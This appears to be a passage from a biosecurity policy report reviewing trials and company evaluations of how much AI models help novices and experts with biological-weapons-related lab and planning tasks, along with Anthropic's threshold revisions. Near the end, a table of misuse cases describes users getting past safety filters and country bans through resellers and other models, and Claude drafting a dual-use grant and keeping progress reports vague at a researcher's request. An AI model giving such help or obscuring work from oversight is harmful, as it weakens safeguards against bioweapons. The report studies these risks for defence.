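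STREAM covers benchmarks, not human uplift studies. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Researchers should disclose:

- how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts in the field;
- whom they recruited, and how they defined a novice;
- what size of effect the study could detect;
- what they did to stop the control group from using AI;
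- what training participants had, which models they used, and whether the safeguards were on.

Some of this information could help an attacker. A full account of a biological task, including the questions that got the best answers from a model, would itself provide uplift. McCaslin and colleagues propose letting developers omit such details from a public report if they share the details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The board also included a representative of each of the trial's two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, but the funders had no authority over the design.

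An independent body can check a company's data and calculations, but this does not replace repeating the study with new people. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which about half of published claims held up with new data, and the effects were typically less than half their original size. To repeat an uplift study, another team would need the task, the grading rules and the same model, any of which may be secret or no longer exist. Amazon tested its model before release and then retrained it to reduce the radiological risk, so outside researchers cannot repeat the study on the version that showed uplift.

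## What trials with novices have found

Researchers have tested uplift for novices mostly in biology, and in the earliest trials participants only had to write plans. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, red teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to plan a biological attack. Teams with a language model wrote plans about as viable as those of teams with only the internet. Scores were slightly higher with one of the two models and slightly lower with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The teams used the public versions, which sometimes refused to answer, so RAND was testing the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. A similar trial that OpenAI ran the same year included 50 students. Those with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, which was also not significant.

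Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it had people without expertise plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from two Claude models as notable, though the groups, with only about eight to ten people each, were too small to measure it precisely. The trial was one reason Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, a step it called "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

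### The Active Site trial

None of these participants had to do any laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site tested novices in the laboratory in an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong and colleagues describe. About four in five of the 153 novices were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, a third from other technical subjects and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

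Three of the five tasks made up the core of the trial, because a person would have to complete all three to make a virus from scratch. For safety, the team chose a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. It is also simpler to make than influenza.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
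| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main result, a risk ratio of 0.79, which is based on only nine successes, four with AI and five without. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks. Their largest gain was in growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Even that gain was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test for improvement.

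Because there were so few successes, the team built a statistical model after seeing the results that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. Using this model, the team estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The team also estimated that AI makes completing all three core tasks 1.3 times as likely.

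Such an analysis deserves less weight than the main result, but the upper end of its interval makes a very large effect unlikely. These models probably gave these users much less than the fivefold increase that would worry Vaccaro and colleagues.

Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got before they failed or ran out of time. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, which makes this result less conclusive. Someone who never starts a task can't succeed at any later step, so a modest advantage at the beginning can produce a lead at many later steps. A separate analysis of each task estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

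AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Both they and the control group named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to think the models were helping them less, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked respondents what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

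| Who made the forecast | Internet only (median) | Internet and AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated novices. Their median estimate for novices with a chatbot was only 1.3 times their median for novices without one, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters and about 2.3 times for the whole sample. The virologists, who knew the work well, apparently thought that a beginner could learn it in eight weeks with or without a chatbot. The sample included only 17 virologists, so this is only suggestive.

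Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about the risk that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the result and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

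The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of AI users and 5% of the control group succeeded. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the danger. Tiers of danger based directly on a trial's risk ratio could therefore mislead. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught, which a trial of laboratory skills doesn't measure.

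### Larger gains on screen and on paper

In Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology problems, AI helped novices much more, with a main odds ratio of 4.16 and a risk ratio of about 3.4. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, for example, they scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

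*Novice Uplift?*, a commentary, argues that the fourfold multiplier sounds more impressive than it is, because people with AI were still wrong about five times in six. That is a fair criticism of the headline, but some of the tests were so hard that experts also failed most of the questions, partly because participants had to pick out every true statement in a list to score at all.

A less obvious weakness is that six of the study's problem sets depended on only ten people, none with a science background. The other 47 participants worked on the coding and longer problem-solving tasks, usually one task each. The ten alternated between working with AI and without it, which removes differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. But what someone learns from a chatbot on one task may help them on the next, when they are supposed to be working unaided.

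AI made no clear difference on the set that involved a long virology design problem. People with AI averaged 0.534, and people without it averaged 0.582. According to *Novice Uplift?*, this was the only task that tested dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both peaceful and military uses, and it gave the noisiest results. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. They also suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper at the start reduced the benefit of AI. If they are right, much of what AI offers on such a problem is finding the right document, so there is little room for uplift when the control group already has it.

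Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, for example by 0.492 to 0.253 on a molecular biology test. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211. However, some participants had found the questions online, so the novices' higher score may not mean that they improved on the model's work.

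The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a task closer to laboratory work, in which non-experts wrote step-by-step protocols for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute rates protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has also checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

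This too is an odds ratio, and the institute doesn't give the success rates behind it. If 5% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the AI group's rate would be about 20%, or four times as high. If 50% had, the AI group's rate would be about 82%, or only 1.6 times as high. A treaty body would need to know roughly what the internet group's success rate was before it could place the result in a tier.

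### Why the results differ

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot, gave ten people a three-day laboratory task of getting harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the group without AI, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

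| Task | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks at Active Site | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |
| Growing cells at Active Site | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 |
| The Los Alamos task, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues' computer problems | about 5% | about 17% | 3.4 | 12 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In percentage points, AI users gained slightly more in growing cells than on the computer problems. The risk ratios look very different because more than half of the control group could grow cells unaided, while hardly anyone could answer the computer problems. Growing cells was the most favourable of the five Active Site tasks, so this comparison makes that trial's results look better than they were overall. Still, the gap between the computer and laboratory results is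 narrower than the headline findings of a fourfold gain and no gain suggest.

The two large studies both ran in 2025 and offered participants o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain why their results differ. The Los Alamos volunteers seemed to gain more, though they used an older model, o1. Age probably helps explain why RAND and OpenAI found so little uplift in 2024. It also matters a great deal when applying any of these results to the models of late 2026.

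Users' skill is another possible explanation. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, whereas Hong and colleagues gave theirs four hours of general training. The UK AI Security Institute says that in its unpublished laboratory studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear relationship between use and success, but its estimate was too imprecise to contradict the institute's finding. Such a relationship would be hard to interpret anyway, because determined people may both use AI more and succeed more, and people who are stuck may also use it more.

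The details of the Active Site trial fit badly with the most natural explanation, that people can copy an answer from a chatbot but not manual skill, though that explanation is surely partly right. Assembling DNA begins with a puzzle that a participant can solve entirely on a computer, while growing cells depends on careful handling. Yet AI users did better at growing cells and slightly worse at assembling DNA. When the team planned the trial, it assumed the reverse pattern, with AI raising success at assembling DNA from 58.5% to 85.5% and at growing cells only from 53% to 58%.

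### Wrong advice about DNA

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, explained much of this puzzle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* re-examined the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks. Before doing any laboratory work on the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 people went on to succeed. The choice therefore looked easy, and the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

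But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of them (41%) did succeed, whereas the original figures imply a success rate of 21% (12 out of 56). The models had often recommended the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and novices had little chance of noticing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but deferring only helps when the models are right.

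If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. This rough estimate of the effect of bad advice is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory.

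Better advice on assembling DNA would not have changed the main result much, though. Only 18% of AI users produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks, even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly. And because the reanalysis covers only the AI group, it doesn't show how often people with only the internet chose the wrong pieces. It explains why AI gave its users no advantage better than why so few people in either group succeeded.

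According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. They think a trial with newer models could find more uplift. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more cautious. They already knew the 2025 result, and their median forecast was that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Parry and colleagues add that AI has tended to improve on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expect.

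Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on hands-on uplift is about models that are more than a year old. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, which is within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost. Staffing was a tighter constraint, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict how well people do, with companies relying on the cheaper tests in between. Relying on those tests would be tolerable if a company can tighten the model's safeguards later, but not if people have already downloaded the model.

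### How much does inexperience protect?

These trials draw on an older argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. If making biological weapons requires a lot of it, a chatbot that only produces text may never enable a novice to make one.

Several researchers regard tacit knowledge as a serious barrier. The Los Alamos team thinks the obstacle for an untrained person is often skill, not knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call expertise and tacit knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, although they fear that AI is now lowering it. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. They also think people learn some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. The participants' preference for YouTube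 is consistent with this view.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and they estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn:

- Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping equipment sterile, take days with supervision and weeks without.
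- Carrying out a procedure in the right order, or recognizing common failures such as contamination, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions takes months to years.
- Working out why something has failed in a way that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the hardest of these skills are real barriers for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones, which large numbers of people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Much of the training material is free, and many procedures tolerate mistakes.

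Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone working alone could do. The Active Site trial is a better test, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the control group used the internet to teach themselves to grow human cells, which people often assume takes a mentor. But few novices in either group produced the virus, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Jia and colleagues could answer that eight weeks is at the short end of their own estimate for learning to carry out a procedure, and an attacker could take longer.

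Brent and McKelvey go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), concluding that existing models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published their paper a year after its own red-team exercise had found no significant effect. The Active Site result makes it harder to believe that the models of 2025 could have guided most beginners, but it doesn't refute their conclusion, since an average undergraduate may be much less persistent than the motivated users they describe.

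If Jia and colleagues are right that anyone can learn the basic skills from free material, AI's help with those skills should rank low by uplift, even though the absolute risk is higher than many people assume. AI would then have more room to help with expert judgment, which takes years of practice and is where novices are weakest.

Current models are still unreliable guides to laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked AI agents what a laboratory should do next in 20 real decisions taken from drug discovery and genomics records. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience.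 A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. A trained biologist can at least recognize bad advice, which is one reason some people think trials should concentrate on experts instead.

A new trial could settle part of the argument by giving everyone a correct written plan before they start. If AI users still did better, the models would be helping with the hands-on work. If both groups did equally well and most people succeeded, Jia and colleagues would be right that the basic skills are a weak barrier, and AI would mainly help with planning. If most people in both groups failed, tacit knowledge would look like a real obstacle, at least for the length of the trial. The closest evidence so far comes from the 29 people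 who had a workable plan in 2025, 17 of whom failed.

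## Whether help to experts matters more

Even a conclusive trial of novices would not show how much AI helps people who already know some biology. Critics of the Active Site trial have argued that it tested the wrong people. They think help to experts matters more, because experts are closer to success and can attempt a worse weapon. Others think help to novices matters more, because there are so many of them and they are held back mainly by lack of skill.

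### Many novices or a few experts

AI's help to experts can add more or less harm than its help to non-experts. The harm AI adds through each group is the number of would-be attackers in it, times the rise in their chance of success, times the harm per success.

Suppose one American in a million would kill huge numbers of people if they could. The United States has more than 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a PhD in biology. At that rate, there would be about 300 would-be attackers without such a PhD and an expected 0.2 with one, which means a roughly one-in-five chance that even one biology PhD is a would-be attacker. The other figures in this table are invented.

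| Group | Would-be attackers | Rise in chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 | 0.1 points | 1,000 | 300 |
| Experts, same weapon | 0.2 | 10 points | 1,000 | 20 |
| Experts, worse weapon | 0.2 | 10 points | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Novices, with a model that barely helps them | 300 | 0.001 points | 1,000 | 3 |

If both groups would use the same weapon, AI adds 15 times as much harm through novices as through experts. If the experts' weapon would kill 100 times as many people, AI adds nearly seven times as much harm through experts. If the model barely helps novices, it adds more harm through experts even with the same weapon. Because novices are 1,500 times as numerous here, help to experts matters more only if the rise in success multiplied by the harm is more than 1,500 times as large for an expert as for a novice.

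The weakest assumption is that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. A senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Two cases don't establish a rate, but they make 0.2 look low. Counting individuals also leaves out that a cult or a government can recruit the experts it needs.

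There is also historical evidence for the view that help to novices matters. Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and use the case to argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments assume. The case is better evidence about chemistry than about growing viruses.

The anthrax case also suggests a limit to how much AI can help experts. Someone with that much skill may not need AI, and AI can add little to a chance of success that is already high. The people with the most to gain may be in between, such as a trained biologist who could manage most of a project but has never done one crucial part of it. A study that sorts people only into novices and experts could miss them.

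Anthropic has published risk estimates for well-resourced threat actors, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes and disputes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For each actor, the company puts the chance of an attempt to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%. It puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and the high ones 1 in 500. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such actors.

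The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the product settles very little. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chances of an attempt and of use are too low, given what large states have done. He also points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, which is the point in dispute.

The critics of novice trials also argue that skilled users should get useful help from a new model before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. If regulators wait until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have been benefiting for years.

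Help to experts may matter more in difficult research. This is less plausible for basic skills, where experts have nothing to learn. In applying its capability thresholds, Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but has concluded that none can yet replace a top specialist. The two thresholds concern different weapons, so the order in which models reach them doesn't show whether experts or people with basic training benefit first from the same model on the same task.

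### What trials with experts have found

Experts are harder to study than novices because they differ so much from one another. A postdoctoral researcher who has grown cells for three years and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts. In a small trial, most of the professors could end up in the same group by chance. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert works both with and without AI, as ten of the novices did in Zhang and colleagues' study.

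A crossover study can need far fewer participants than a study with separate groups. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, it needs (1 − r) ÷ 2 times as many. With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts in a crossover study would give as precise an estimate as 100 in separate groups. This reduction depends on the two tasks being equally hard and on the first having little effect on how people do the second. Researchers would also have to record how long the work took, since an expert who would have finished without AI can only gain time or quality from using it.

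OpenAI's 2024 trial with students also included 50 people with biology PhDs and laboratory experience. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts with only the internet, while the gain for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. We would expect these results if experts benefit more from a model, but OpenAI did not consider the gains conclusive, and the difference between the experts' and students' gains is even less certain.

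Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more recent trial. Anthropic limited the model's April 2026 release to selected partners, mainly because of its hacking skills. In the trial, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

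| Who wrote the protocol | People or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best one had two critical failures, as did the best one from the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and no group's average was near that.

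Results from groups this small can be misleading. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The model alone did about as well as the biologists using it, so the biologists' training seems to have added little to the protocols. Their training might have added more in a laboratory, where Anthropic expects even a perfect protocol to be hard to carry out.

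A rough calculation suggests why such results could still matter more for experts than for novices. It assumes that the 18 failures are equally likely and independent, which is certainly too simple. Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 failures then means a 0.03% chance of a flawless protocol, and Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 means a 0.7% chance. If someone who could spot and correct three-quarters of the failures took over the protocol, those chances would rise to about 18% and 33%.

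| Who uses the protocol | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Risk ratio | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who catches no failures | 0.03% | 0.7% | 27 | 0.7 |
| Someone who catches three-quarters | 18% | 33% | 1.9 | 15 |

Measuring uplift as a ratio makes the same improvement in the model look far larger for the novice, while measuring it as a difference makes the improvement look far larger for the expert. People who disagree about whose uplift matters may be using different measures without noticing.

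Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology, immunology and biosecurity to work with Mythos Preview on catastrophic scenarios and rate how much it helped. A 0 meant it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2. Only two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

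Several of these specialists independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. That would support the people who worry about novices, but one specialist suggested that people may instead be failing to notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. Specialists did notice serious mistakes, including a suggestion that would have guaranteed failure.

In another exercise, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. Outside experts judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed, and that the results were similar to those for earlier models. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but all ten participants had the model, so graders had to guess what each would have written without it. By contrast, the specialists in the rating exercise regularly produced largely feasible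 scenarios. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have.

By September the ratings had barely changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports a median rating of 2 from the biology experts. Those who had also tested the previous version, Mythos 5, rated the new one the same or lower. Of three chemistry experts, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. With so few raters, one person's opinion can change the result, and a five-step scale may be too coarse to show an improvement between two models.

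The card's table of evaluations no longer includes the protocol trial or the scenario exercise, so nobody can use them to compare Mythos 5.1 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic again found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Such mistakes protect against misuse by novices much more than misuse by experts.

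### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Until May 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In its April card, Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, because they made people more productive in general. The company had meant a much larger change, such as constant access to a world-leading expert, and expected to revise its policy.

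Anthropic made this change in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26 and introduced the test of whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. It explained in one line that it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern".

The old wording needed fixing, since a threshold that almost every model crosses is no use for ranking models. The new version is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 and not only far worse ones, as the old version did.

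But the change also affected how Anthropic classified its models. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and called its judgment much less clear than for earlier models. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of the risk from all its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company found that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to argue that such models were below the threshold.

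The practical effect was smaller than this suggests. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too, but still restricted access to the model's more advanced biology research skills, as it had with Mythos 5.

Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but objects that the new threshold excludes every other route to a new weapon. Suppose a state already employs the specialists it needs and would take ten years to develop a weapon. If AI cut that to four years, it would not have replaced any experts, so the model might stay below the threshold even though it made the world more dangerous. Anthropic had said in its April card that it was uncertain how much AI might speed up actors who already have the expertise.

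Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's assumption that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups working on known weapons. He agrees that these groups could manage without AI, but thinks making the work much easier still matters. He also thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because commitments are meant to hold when they are inconvenient. Anthropic could reply that it announced the likely revision in April, before it released Mythos 5.

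The two sides disagree less than this suggests about how much help is worrying. Mowshowitz is not very concerned about increases like the 1.4-fold one that Hong and colleagues estimated for novices. He worries about people working perhaps ten times as fast or more, and most of all about people doing things they could not do before, for example because AI replaces a specialist they lack.

Substitution has the advantage that researchers could measure it directly, with three groups of teams. One would have neither a specialist nor AI, another would have a specialist, and the last would have AI. The share of the specialist's contribution that AI could replace would be

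(score with AI − score with neither) ÷ (score with specialist − score with neither).

If teams scored 30 on their own, 70 with a specialist and 60 with AI, then AI would have raised their score by 75% as much as the specialist did. Treaty negotiators or a company would still have to decide how close to 100% counts as replacing the specialist.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is an exercise in its September card. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

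Anthropic concluded that generalists with AI largely made up for their lack of expertise. AI could have replaced the specialists' knowledge, or the task may never have required much of it. Every team had AI, so the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. The task was also defensive, so a good result may be weak evidence about making a weapon.

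Some further evidence comes from testing Mythos Preview alone on an RNA design problem. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology. The model's average score was in the top quarter of their scores, though below the best. A model that matches strong applicants on a task of two or three hours is still far from able to replace one of the few people who could lead a weapons programme.

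Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 below the new threshold: it produces few original ideas, its strategic judgment is poor, its technical estimates are unreliable, and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The last reason is particularly relevant because it means a team using the model still needs an expert to check the model's work.

Outside reviewers who read the September card agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but criticized how Anthropic reached its decision. The decision depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. Anthropic may also have underestimated the model on the RNA problem by limiting it to about $50 of computing, while people had two to three hours of expensive professional time.

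The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although METR had examined its ability to automate AI research. When a decision depends on a few private judgments, an outsider can hardly check it using the published scores alone. The reviewers suggested letting a third party see the unpublished evidence and question the company about it.

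### Scientists who came to Claude for help

Trials measure what recruits can do, but not who seeks help with dangerous biology. AI companies have some evidence on this because they can see how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

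| Who was using Claude | The work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists | A grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | A safety filter blocked the application, though Claude later helped edit the project's research papers |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Planning and analysis of research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
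| A customer of an unauthorized reseller | A grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them | The work went largely unblocked |
| A researcher in a national programme | The redesign of toxins | The work went largely unblocked, and the researcher had Claude keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

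All five cases involve working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's ban on use in certain countries, but ordinary researchers in those countries must do the same to use Claude. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

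The cases show that trained people with institutional backing want this kind of help and will go to some trouble to get it, but not that experts outnumber novices among dangerous users. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a novice who asks openly for a weapon may be refused and never appear in such a report. The company regards open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

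The cases also cannot show uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have done without Claude. A grant application took an hour with Claude, but a virologist could have written one in a few weeks, and writing may not have been what was holding up the research. Anthropic calls the help with bird flu research limited, but it is estimating from the conversations, with no comparison group and little knowledge of what happened in the laboratory. The company does not present the cases as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

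After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the first platform, the operators returned within days. They also built a system that used more permissive models from other companies for questions Claude would refuse, so the moving baseline is the relevant one for those users. In the bird flu case, however, the filters reduced the help available, because the researcher had to fall back on models that cannot do expert-level biology.

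The venom and toxin projects expose a different weakness in Anthropic's filter. Anthropic had built it to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons, so it let through experts who were designing new molecules. Technical questions do not reliably reveal a scientist's intentions, and a filter strict enough to stop these projects would also block much medical research. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It followed this approach in November, when it offered the public a version with strong biology safeguards and let biomedical organizations apply for the other version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

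Trusted-access programmes work well against novices, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them, but less well against experts, the group that critics of novice trials worry about. The researcher who probably sent the anthrax letters, for example, held a senior post in biodefence and would have been a strong candidate for trusted access.

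## Whether one scale can cover biology, cyberattacks and AI acting alone

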